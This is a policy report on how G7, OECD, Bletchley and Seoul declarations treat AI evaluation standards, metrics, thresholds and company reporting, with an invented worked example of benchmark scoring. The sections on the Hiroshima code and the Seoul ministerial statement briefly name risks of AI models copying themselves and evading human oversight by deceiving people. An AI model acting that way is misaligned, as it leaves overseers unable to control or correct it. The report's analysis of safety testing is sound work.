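# Technical standards and evaluation metrics in government declarations on advanced AI: what was promised and what was carried out

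## What declarations, standards and evaluations are, and how one can lead to another

Since 2023, governments have issued joint declarations on advanced artificial intelligence, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The declarations come from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, a series of international summits that began in Britain, and the United Nations. In many of them, the signatories call for international technical standards, agreed ways to measure what AI models can do, and software to run the measurements. After a declaration is signed, somebody still has to take on the work, write down a method and test it on real models. The method becomes binding only if it is put into a law or a contract.

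### Declarations, treaties and laws

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that the parties intend to create rights and duties under international law. A declaration usually lacks that intention. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the word "declaration" to state aspirations without binding themselves, as they did at Rio in 1992. But some declarations are treaties, such as the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong that Britain and China concluded in 1984. Whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended, which readers mostly have to infer from the wording.

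Treaty lawyers use different words for binding and non-binding texts. Malaysia told the UN General Assembly's legal committee that it uses "shall" and "agree" in binding texts and prefers "will" and "decide" in others, one of many national practices collected in Forteau (2025), *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*. A Council of Europe terminology table pairs the treaty word "obligations" with the non-binding word "commitments". When ministers announce "commitments" on AI testing, they are therefore using the usual non-binding substitute for "obligations", although the word sounds strong to a lay reader. States differ in their usage, however, and Forteau found that in general no single indicator is decisive.

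The International Law Commission, the UN body that clarifies and codifies international law, is now trying to define non-binding international agreements. Its drafting committee has provisionally defined one as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law, according to a June 2026 statement by the committee's chair (Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). The words "as such" are there because a non-binding text may still have force under a country's own law, and lawyers may cite it as evidence of how states understand an existing treaty. Repetition alone does not make a text binding. Forteau recalls the South China Sea arbitration, in which the tribunal refused to treat political statements as binding merely because the two governments had made them several times. Signatories are therefore about as free, legally, after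 several AI summits that endorse international standards as they are after one.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard law" for laws passed by a legislature and regulations adopted by the executive, and "soft law" for standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles. Soft law such as a standard can become a requirement if a parliament refers to it in a statute or a ministry refuses to buy software that does not meet it. If several countries refer to the same standard, a company can prepare once for all of them, which is a large part of why declarations call for international standards in particular.

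### Technical standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is a document with rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", in the wording of HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from Croatia's national standards body. The last two conditions exclude a good deal. A company's safety policy is not a standard, however detailed, and neither is a government's advice to industry. The names that recur in AI declarations and their aftermath are these:

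- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies and covers most fields of technology and management.
- IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology and shares a committee on information technology with ISO.
- ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is the UN agency for telecommunications and writes standards for networks and related services.
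- CEN and CENELEC, the general and the electrotechnical European standards committees, write European standards, including the "harmonised" ones that help companies show they meet an EU law.
- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency that specialises in measurement. It publishes guidance and contributes to international standards but cannot adopt one alone.

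Governments cannot simply order an international standard. A draft from the joint committee of ISO and IEC becomes an International Standard only if at least 75% of the national members voting approve it (ISO/IEC, 1994). Some of those members are private associations, and company engineers do much of the drafting.

Standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, according to HZN. The results for AI testing are far from consolidated. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments by March 2026 on a voluntary draft, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A standard written too early may fix a poor test in place for years, but without any standard each laboratory measures in its own way and nobody can compare the results.

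Showing that a product or an organisation meets a standard or a law requires a separate check, called conformity assessment. The maker can do the check and declare the result, or an independent body can do it and issue a certificate. An independent check costs more and usually convinces more people.

### Evaluations, by way of an example

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model can find security flaws in software. An evaluator collects 200 short programs, each with one flaw that human experts have already confirmed, and asks the model to point to the faulty line. It gets three attempts at each program. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

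The whole exercise is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or will do if a user pushes it. Each program is a test item and each attempt a trial. These terms follow *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of nine countries and the European Union. If the evaluator fixes the 200 programs and the scoring rule so that others can compare models on them, the set is a benchmark. Examples include GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In 2026, NIST used results from 22 models on these three to show how to state the uncertainty in a score. Usage varies, and the Network notes that it calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" where many others say "benchmark". A testing tool is the software that sends the items to the model, records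 the answers and often scores them. Governments have backed tools such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

The metric is the quantity in which the evaluator expresses the result, and the same trials can give different figures depending on the metric. Suppose the model finds the flaw on all three attempts in 96 programs, on two attempts in 32, on one attempt in 20, and never in the remaining 52. It has succeeded in 372 of 600 trials (62%), but it has solved 148 of the 200 programs at least once (74%) and only 96 of them every time (48%). The 74% is the relevant figure for someone worried about attackers, who can try again as often as they like, while a company that wants a dependable code reviewer should care about the 48%.

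Each figure also has a margin of error. If the 200 programs are a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of the 74% is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, and the usual 95% range runs from roughly 68% to 80%. If a second laboratory draws its own 200 programs and reports 71%, the two results are consistent. The evaluator needs four times as many programs to halve the margin.

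The score may not show what a minister would like it to show. A model that can spot a flaw in a short program can't necessarily break into a hospital's network. Because every program in the test contains a flaw, the test doesn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm over sound code. If the programs were already on the internet when the developer trained the model, the score may partly reflect memory. The Network asks evaluators to define what they intend to measure before they start, and to limit their claims to that.

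### Managing a risk and measuring a model

Declarations often refer to "standards" without distinguishing standards for managing risk from standards for testing models. A risk-management standard covers who in the company is responsible for a decision, whether staff have been trained, and whether the company keeps and reviews records. An auditor can check all of this without examining the model. A testing standard specifies the test items, the number of attempts, the scoring and the metric, so that two competent laboratories get comparable results. A company could therefore be certified under a risk-management standard even if nobody had measured whether its model finds software flaws.

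Both kinds of work appear in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7 governments issued in 2023. The first action covers identifying and reducing risks, with internal and independent external testing. The risks to examine include a model's capacity to help discover software vulnerabilities. The fifth action covers policies, accountability and staff procedures. A company could show real progress on the fifth action while doing little on the first.

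A standard on testing may not specify which test to use. In 2025 NIST outlined a draft standard that would help practitioners design a suitable testing approach for their own systems. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a further draft framework, which gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of a single test for everyone. This is sensible for a bank with an unusual chatbot, but it does little to help a regulator rank ten models on one scale.

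A testing method also does not set a pass mark. The Network excludes the interpretation of results from its guide. Deciding that 74% is too dangerous means setting a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said that more safeguards, or a halt, must follow. Setting one requires a judgement about acceptable risk, which the people who write test methods have no special authority to make.

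### How to read a promise

The first things to check in a declaration's sentences are the verb and who is supposed to act. Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored summit promises since 1996, using rules set out in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). They count a sentence as a commitment if it is distinct, precise, politically binding and about the future, and if it binds the signatories themselves, a condition they call "we-ness". "We will", "we pledge" and "we agree" count as commitments. "Encourage", "support" and "should" count in some contexts, and "welcome" and "urge" do not count.

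By that test, much of the G7 code is not a promise by governments, because most of its sentences begin with "organizations" and leave the action to developers. The passage on technical standards only encourages developers to contribute to standards and to use them "where appropriate". In a few places the governments wrote that "organizations commit" to something, which can be true only of organisations that choose to endorse the code. The governments themselves made one political commitment, to develop proposals for tools that would monitor how organisations carry out the actions.

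The phrases that recur in AI declarations ask for quite different amounts of work.

| Wording | What the signatories take on | Evidence that they did it |
|---|---|---|
| "We will adopt" a standard | Using it themselves | The standard appears in national rules or purchasing terms |
| "We will advance the development of" standards | Working towards standards, with no duty to finish or use them | Experts, money or drafts sent to a standards body |
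| "We encourage" companies to use standards | Persuasion | Guidance, publicity, perhaps incentives |
| "Where appropriate", added to any of these | Less, since whoever acts also judges when it applies | Hard to find, because inaction may count as judgement |

Governments may also use a declaration to ask standards bodies to act, for example by calling on ISO to speed up its work. This is only a request unless the governments also say they will pay for the work or send people to do it.

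The Global Governance Program has some evidence that the strength of a commitment's verb affects whether governments comply. Of 21 commitments it assessed from the G7's 1996 summit in Lyon, the 12 with strong verbs averaged 78% compliance and the 9 with weak ones 60%. An analysis of more than 200 G20 commitments likewise found that the strength of the verb predicted compliance better than the other factors tested. The sorting of verbs is rough, though, and "promote" is among the doubtful verbs in one of the manual's lists and among the strong ones in another. Governments may also reserve strong verbs for things they already intend to do, in which case the verb reflects their intention but doesn't itself affect compliance.

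### The five stages of implementation

To compare declarations that differ so much in wording, this reference uses a yardstick of its own, with five stages:

1. **A text.** Governments put the promise in writing.
2. **A body with the task.** A particular institution takes responsibility for the work.
3. **A published method or standard.** Outsiders can read how to carry out the test or meet the requirement.
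4. **Use in real tests.** Evaluators apply it to actual AI models.
5. **A legal or contractual requirement.** Somebody must use it, and faces a consequence for failing to.

The Toronto researchers use a longer scale, which runs from an official mentioning a promise in passing, through money, staff and programmes, to legislation and enforcement. Because it covers climate and trade as well as AI, it has no separate level for publishing a test method or for using one. On the scale used in this report, a government that only repeats its promise at the next summit stays at the first stage.

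In an invented example, ten governments meet and declare, "We will develop a common method for testing whether advanced AI can find software flaws." This promise is stage one. It uses a strong verb, commits the governments themselves to act, and lets a reader check whether they did. The promise reaches stage two six months later, when the governments assign the work to a group of national AI institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI) and each institute lends two engineers. If the governments had announced the group but never staffed it, it would have existed in little more than name.

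After a year the group publishes its method. Each test uses 200 newly drawn programs and allows three attempts at each. The metric is the share solved at least once, and every score has a margin of error. This is stage three, although the document is not yet an international standard because no recognised standards body has approved it. Two institutes then run the method on the same new model and get 74% and 71%. This is stage four, and it also shows that the method gives similar results when different institutes run it. One of the ten countries then passes a law requiring developers to run the test before releasing a model, and another writes the test into its contracts for government software. The promise is now at stage five in those two countries and still at stage four in the other eight.

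Real cases seldom follow the stages in order. A parliament can require testing before anyone has written the method, and an institute can test models for years with methods it keeps private, so it reaches stage four with nothing in stage three. Standards can also enter national rules without an AI declaration, because world trade law already obliges countries to use relevant international standards as a basis for many technical regulations. An event that follows a declaration is not necessarily a result of it. In the invented case, the connection between promise and law is clear because the same governments and institutes appear at every step. Where those links are missing, the law may have other causes.

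## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting system

The leaders of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union met in Hiroshima in May 2023. They told their ministers to hold talks, called the Hiroshima AI Process, on generative AI, which produces text and images. The leaders themselves also committed to "further advancing multi-stakeholder approaches to the development of standards for AI", meaning that companies, researchers and civil society would take part as well as governments. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), a paper for the G7 Research Group in Toronto, lists this among six AI commitments from the summit.

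The code of conduct followed on 30 October 2023. In it, the governments left the work on standards largely to companies and committed to finding a way to monitor them. They did so, and since February 2025 companies have been able to file public reports on how they apply the code. There were 60 reports by the end of November 2026. The G7 has done much less on standards than on monitoring.

### Standards and testing in the code

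Action 10 of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is titled "Advance the development of and, where appropriate, adoption of international technical standards". The G7 uses it to encourage companies to work with standards bodies on watermarks, cybersecurity policies, public reporting and their own "testing methodologies". It places particular emphasis on standards that would help people tell AI-generated content from other content.

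The reference to testing was new. The G7 had based the code on a shorter text, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, whose principle 10 mentions watermarking and standards bodies but not testing. The code also weakened the wording on standards, from "includes contributing" in principle 10 to saying that companies "are encouraged" to contribute.

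The G7 named no standard, standards body or date for action 10, so a company that wanted to follow it would have to decide nearly all the details for itself. Having one engineer on a watermarking committee might be enough to comply.

Action 4 is worded more firmly. Companies "should establish or join mechanisms" to develop and adopt shared safety standards and tools, though again only "where appropriate". The standards don't have to come from ISO or another recognised body, so an industry association could write them for its own members.

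Action 1, on testing, is longer and more concrete. Companies should test their systems in secure environments at several points in the systems' life, especially before release, and document the tests. One method is red-teaming, in which people act as attackers to find weaknesses. The G7 listed seven groups of risks to examine, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could harm an entire city.

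The list covers what to test, but companies still have to choose how. Two companies might each test whether their model makes it easier to build a biological weapon, one by asking the model 50 multiple-choice questions and the other by spending a month watching novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. Both would have followed action 1, but nobody could compare their results. The testing is meant to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but the G7 did not define "unreasonable". Elsewhere in the code, the governments tell companies not to deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, without defining "substantial".

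Under action 3, companies should publish a report on every significant new release, with evaluation details and red-teaming results. If companies did this fully, outsiders could see the scores, although each company could still choose its own metrics and format.

Under the code, jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to carrying out the actions. The G7 offered the code as guidance while governments worked out more lasting rules.

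### From the code to a questionnaire

G7 ministers took up the monitoring promise in March 2024, at a meeting in Trento under Italy's presidency. In the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, they planned tools to monitor how organisations apply the code, but only those organisations that had voluntarily committed to it. They then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, to develop the mechanism, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Companies tested a draft that summer. The G7 settled the final version in December 2024, and the OECD opened it for submissions on 7 February 2025, according to a timeline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

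The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, and companies could answer at any length. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It has the same seven sections, but companies now tick boxes for many answers and write out the rest, as the ministry explains in a guide for Japanese companies, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026).

The table below compares the main questions on evaluation and standards in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* and its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

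| Subject | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Describe how you test whether a system is fit to leave the development stage | Tick methods on a list that includes red-teaming, public benchmarks and internal benchmarks; say whether a national AI institute took part |
| Metrics | Say whether you use risk metrics and "with what caveats" | Name your tools and metrics, if possible from an OECD catalogue; describe the evidence you need before release |
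| Thresholds | Explain how you define types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks" | Explain how you set the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" |
| Standards | Say whether you use international standards or best practices for risk evaluation, governance and content labelling | For risk evaluation, tick "contributes", "uses", both or neither, then tick which standards |

The threshold question is probably the most useful change. In 2023 the G7 left "unreasonable" undefined, and now the OECD asks each company to define it. The OECD points companies to the capability thresholds that developers promised at the 2024 Seoul summit (covered in a later section). A company without formal thresholds may instead describe how it makes decisions about severe risks.

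Readers will learn less from the standards question. The OECD's four examples are ISO/IEC standards covering information security management, AI management systems, risk management and impact assessment. None is a method for measuring what a model can do, yet a company with an ordinary information-security certificate can truthfully tick "uses". In the metrics fields, the OECD asks companies to name their metrics but not to give the results, so a company could report that it measures how often its model refuses harmful requests and leave out the figure.

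Canada's government published a toolkit for small businesses after its 2025 G7 presidency. According to the Japanese guide's summary, the toolkit lists action 10 among three actions that small businesses find especially difficult to apply. It suggests that they buy from vendors whose products conform to AI standards and look for chances to join industry-led standards work. If many buyers followed the first suggestion, vendors would have a commercial reason to adopt standards that the code only encourages.

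### Who has reported

At the end of November 2026, the OECD list held 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, 16 of which had reported in both years. (One American entry in each year has no name beside it. The 2025 one is Google's, since the Japanese guide names Google among that year's participants, and the 2026 one probably is too.)

Of the developers best known for advanced models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google reported in both 2025 and 2026, and Canada's Cohere joined in 2026. Amazon reported in 2025 but not in 2026. Meta and xAI have never reported, and neither has any Chinese developer. Only organisations based in OECD countries, in members of the Global Partnership on AI or in places that adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation may take part.

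France's Mistral is also missing. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it named Mistral and Amazon among 55 organisations that had pledged to use it. Six months later, 20 of the 55 had a 2026 report on the list. The OECD had encouraged them to file by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis.

The growth in participation is weak evidence about advanced AI, because the G7 wrote the code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems" but the OECD accepts reports from almost any organisation that develops or deploys AI. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea both submitted reports in 2026. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, the year of France's G7 presidency. Wider participation may well help small businesses manage AI, which was one of the aims of version 2.0, but it does not help anyone compare frontier models.

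Japan has also gathered governments outside the G7 into a Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support the aim of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Companies and international organisations can join its Partners' Community. The group agreed an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026. Terakawa's *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process* counts 66 countries and 38 organisations in the process as a whole. The 60 reports come from organisations in only 11 countries, so most member governments have declared support without any company in their country submitting a report.

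### What the reports contain and who checks them

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. Companies generally said that they combined quantitative metrics with expert judgement, and many used red-teaming. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that would trigger extra safeguards. Large technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods than the rest. Larger firms were also piloting watermarks and similar labels, which the G7 had stressed in action 10, but adoption was limited.

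The reports show what companies say they do. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the quality of the answers. They read all 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped to design the system or might use it. Most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates or benchmark scores. Readers often could not tell whether a company had already adopted a practice or was only planning it.

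Some of the vagueness came from the questions. Many had the form "Does your organization do X?", so a company could answer yes and add a paragraph of generalities. But Bogen and colleagues also noticed that firms under intense public scrutiny, which had the staff to answer in detail, sometimes gave less detail than others and pointed to their own published documents. This is convenient for the firm, but it makes reports harder to compare, and the firm can later change what it reported by editing the linked page, without filing a new report.

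The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with material on particular models, and one focused on a specific model. In action 3 of the code, the G7 asked for reports on each significant release, which a company-wide report cannot replace. For example, a developer might change its tests between two models and mention neither set in its annual report.

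The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that OECD staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". They check that the organisation is in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that the links work. The OECD may privately ask for further information, and it may delist an organisation that gave inaccurate answers or acted against its own report. Since staff do not look for such cases, the OECD would presumably rely on a journalist, a rival or an employee to report them. The OECD also says that a listing does not certify compliance with the code.

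Even the rule on timing seems loosely enforced. Organisations must report at least every 12 months or risk delisting. By the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that had reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported for more than a year. Their old reports were still in the OECD's table.

Participants have resisted the obvious remedy of ranking or scoring the reports. They told the OECD that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The worry is reasonable in a voluntary system, because a company that admits to a weakness would look worse than one that stays vague. But Bogen and colleagues argue that if readers cannot compare reports, a company with unusually good practices gets little credit for them and has less reason to take part. They also suspect that some companies dislike comparison because it would expose gaps.

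They suggest more quantitative measurements, examples of good answers, and a statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, but they do not propose ranking. They also want governments and large buyers to consider favouring companies with good reports when they award contracts. Version 2.0 deals with part of this, since ticked boxes are easier to compare than essays, but they are no easier to verify, and the OECD has not taken on verification.

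On this report's five-stage scale, the promise to monitor companies has reached stage three. The OECD is responsible for the monitoring, and its method is public, but the method covers reporting rather than model testing. Action 10 is still at stage one. In the Hiroshima texts, the G7 asked no body to write or choose a testing standard, and the code sets no penalty for companies that ignore existing ones.

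### Kananaskis, Paris and Evian

The G7 leaders shifted their attention from risk towards adoption at their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. They said in their statement on AI that they must "better drive innovation and adoption" of secure and trustworthy AI. Kirton counted 47 commitments in the statement, of which only eight acknowledged any risk. At the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, 21 of 24 AI commitments had dealt with risks. Kirton regards the shift as deliberate.

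Evaluation returned to the agenda the following year. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026), who met in Paris on 29 May 2026, wrote that they would "initiate discussions" to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". The discussions would include the OECD and members of the Network, the group of national AI institutes that compares testing methods. This counts as a real commitment under the Toronto researchers' test, because "we will" binds the ministers themselves and the French presidency gives it a rough deadline of the end of 2026. The commitment is modest, however, since the ministers could meet it by holding a single meeting.

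The ministers want to compare risk assessment frameworks, the overall ways in which companies or governments identify and judge risks. Two frameworks could become easier to compare by adopting the same headings and definitions, even if the laboratories behind them kept using different test items and metrics. The ministers praised the revised reporting system as a platform for bringing such frameworks closer together, which is roughly the limit of what it can do. They mentioned standards by name only to welcome the continued work of a G7 contact group on digital standards.

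The G7 leaders met at Evian in June 2026. Much of their discussion of AI was about access to American models, because the US government had just ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced ones. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share information and identify best practices "as appropriate", but they did not ask anyone for a common test.

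*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), an article for the G7 Research Group, reports that the leaders unanimously agreed to data sharing, impartial evaluation and "common standards" for how to assess AI models and "algorithmic systems". If the leaders meant frontier models, this would be the most direct promise on evaluation standards in any G7 text since 2023.

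But Bitter does not name the source of these words. The article quotes them beside the request to the cyber expert group. That request is in the growth statement, but the words on common standards are not. Without the original passage, it is impossible to tell which systems the leaders meant or who was supposed to do the work. "Algorithmic systems" is a common term in rules for online platforms, and in May the ministers had also announced talks on the scientific evaluation of digital services that children use, so the phrase may come from a text on that subject. It is weak evidence of a G7 promise to standardise tests of advanced AI, and at most it would put such a promise at stage one. Governments cited the Hiroshima process again in their Paris declaration of November 2026, discussed below.

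### What the compliance scores measure

G7 governments seem to keep their promises on AI unusually well, judging by the G7 Research Group's compliance scores. Scott, a legal adviser to the group, puts compliance with digital commitments from the 2024 summit at 94%. Average compliance with six commitments from 2025 had reached 83% by December of that year.

The researchers give each G7 member +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none or for acting against it. They average the members' scores and convert the result linearly to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. A figure of 50% could therefore mean that every member complied partially, or that half complied fully and half did nothing, so it doesn't mean that governments did half of what they promised.

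For the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the group assessed 20 commitments, only one of them specifically about AI. The leaders had promised to ensure that AI makes working life more inclusive and gives people equal opportunities at work. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave seven of the eight members full marks and France a 0, for an average of 0.88, or 94%.

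A member needed at least four "strong actions" to score 100%. Retraining programmes and AI lessons in schools counted as strong actions, so a government could have earned that score without testing any models or sending anyone to a standards committee. Attending meetings and expressing support counted as weak actions, and several of those were enough for partial compliance.

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assesses compliance with 20 of the summit's 148 commitments up to 1 June 2026. Average compliance with the six digital commitments rose to about 91%.

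| Commitment from Kananaskis | December 2025 | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in quantum technology | 100% | 100% |
| Closing digital divides with developing countries | 94% | 94% |
| AI adoption by small and medium-sized businesses | 75% | 88% |
| AI in energy systems and supply chains | 81% | 88% |
| Security measures that resist quantum computers | 63% | 88% |
| Skills for jobs in the quantum sector | 88% | 88% |

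Only two of the six are about AI, and both are about increasing its use. The increase from 83% to 91% came mainly from the security measures against quantum computers and from AI adoption by small businesses, and none of it came from work on evaluation.

Compliance scores from earlier summits also provide little evidence of whether governments carried out their commitments on AI standards. Kirton reports average compliance of 92% on AI since 2018 and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. The average covers four of the 32 AI commitments that leaders made between 2018 and 2023. The scored commitments included separate ones on retraining workers, sharing research and rallying support for the Global Partnership on AI. Kirton lists the 2023 commitment on developing AI standards without a score.

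The scores are still some evidence that G7 governments act on the kinds of digital promises the researchers choose to assess, especially promises to spend money or run programmes. Agreeing on a test method is different because several governments and many companies have to accept the same document. If the researchers scored the ministers' May 2026 promise to "initiate discussions", they might give a high mark for a few well-attended meetings, even if those meetings produced no common method.

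One of the 20 commitments assessed from Kananaskis concerned standards. The leaders promised a roadmap for "standards-based markets" in critical minerals, and this commitment received the lowest score of the 20, 31%. But it was about mining and trade, and a single poor result is weak evidence of how the same governments would handle a standard for testing AI.

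## The Bletchley and Seoul summits: governments promise to test, companies promise thresholds

Two days after the G7 issued its code of conduct, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The G7 had left testing to companies, but at Bletchley ten countries and the EU agreed that governments should have a part in it. At a second summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, 16 companies promised to say in advance which risks would make them hold a model back. Britain has since built an institute that has tested more than 30 systems. Most of the companies have published safety policies, but few of these contain thresholds that an outsider could measure.

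### What 28 countries signed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. China, the United States, India, Brazil and Nigeria were among the signatories, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration mainly concerns "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and some narrower systems that could do harm.

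The Bletchley Declaration covers evaluation near the end, where the signatories set out their agenda. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to deal with them. Those policies would include "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing", more openness from developers, and more expertise in the public sector. The signatories also recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A government could therefore choose metrics that no other country used, or decide that no metric was appropriate yet, and still comply with the declaration.

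The signatories did not mention technical standards. The closest they came was to note that cooperation on common principles and codes of conduct was relevant "where appropriate". They named no metric or tool and assigned nobody to produce one, so the clause on its own is at stage one of this report's scale. The loose wording probably made it easier for governments as far apart as those of China and the United States to sign the same document.

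### A smaller group agrees to test

On the summit's second day, the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU met executives from the main AI companies. China was not at this meeting. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Britain, as chair, recorded the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023).

The governments recognised their "increasing role" in ensuring that outside evaluators test frontier models. The tests should cover capabilities that could damage national security, public safety or society, and should take place both before and after release. Testing before release can delay a dangerous model or lead the developer to add safeguards. After release, evaluators can check what users have discovered about the model and whether the safeguards still work.

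Each government would be responsible for testing models developed in its own country. Since most of the companies present were American, much of the work would fall to the United States. Other governments remained responsible for protecting their citizens from models that reached their countries, and the group planned to share test results with them where it could do so safely.

The group also went further on standards than the declaration did. It said evaluators should take established international standards into account "where possible", and that the governments would "work towards shared methodologies on testing and develop in due course shared standards". Working on shared methods before shared standards is sensible, but the governments set no date and chose no body to do the work.

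Most of these undertakings are weakly worded. The governments "will plan to" do several of them, and their investment in testing depends on "their circumstances". A week later Paul Scully, a British technology minister, described the outcome more firmly, as a joint agreement on testing before and after release. He also said, in a statement the UK Parliament published as *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

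Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers that had promised the UK institute pre-release access had not yet provided it. When the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, the government replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

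### Four texts from Seoul

The same ten countries and the EU issued a leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit, with an annex on AI safety science. Ministers from a wider group agreed a statement the next day. The Australian government published all three texts on one page, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The companies made their promises in a fourth document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and none of the four is legally binding.

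| Text | Who agreed to it | Standards | Evaluation | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | No promise | Support for national AI institutes | No promise; leaders "note" the companies' commitments |
| Statement of Intent | The same leaders | Intend to promote the development and adoption of international standards | May exchange or jointly create evaluations and datasets | No promise |
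| Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | No promise, but a plan for joint testing guidelines | Plan to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Will contribute to international standards and take them into account | Will assess models before release | Will set thresholds and hold back models that would exceed them |

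The leaders promised little on testing in the declaration itself. Its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is the only one of the three government texts that mentions international standards. The leaders wanted compatible technical methods and announced a "shared ambition" for an international network of institutes. The network later ran joint tests, which the next section covers.

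The ministers' statement covers thresholds in the most detail. It describes two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might give real help to a terrorist group or other non-state actor seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

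Britain's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, put this more strongly, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' text did not use the word "shared", and its ambition to have proposals ready for consideration falls short of an agreement to adopt them. The ministers also did not assign the work to a particular institution, which leaves the promise at stage one. China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

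### What the companies promised

The original 16 companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of other Chinese firms a substantial limitation, although it thought voluntary commitments could still set a minimum level of agreement between companies. A few more joined later, and MLex (2025) noticed additional Chinese names on the British government's list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

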